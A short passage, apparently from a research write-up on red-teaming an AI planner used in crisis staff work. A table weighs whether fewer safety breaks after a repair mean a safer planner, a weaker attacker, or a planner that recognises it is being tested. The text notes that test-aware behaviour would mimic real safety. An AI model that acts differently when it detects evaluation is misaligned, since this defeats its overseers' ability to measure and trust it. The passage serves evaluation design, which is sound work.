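| The planner is safer | many breaks in the original planner, few in the repaired one | found as often as before | few breaks |
| The old attacker is weaker | many breaks in both | found less often than before | could go either way |
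| The planner recognises the test | few breaks in the repaired planner | could go either way | more breaks than in crises marked as exercises |

More than one explanation can be true. The last column also works only if the planner treats the label as true. A planner that detects the test and ignores the label would look the same as a safer one in all three columns. To catch it, the developer would have to replay requests from real staff work, which rarely involve a crisis close to war.
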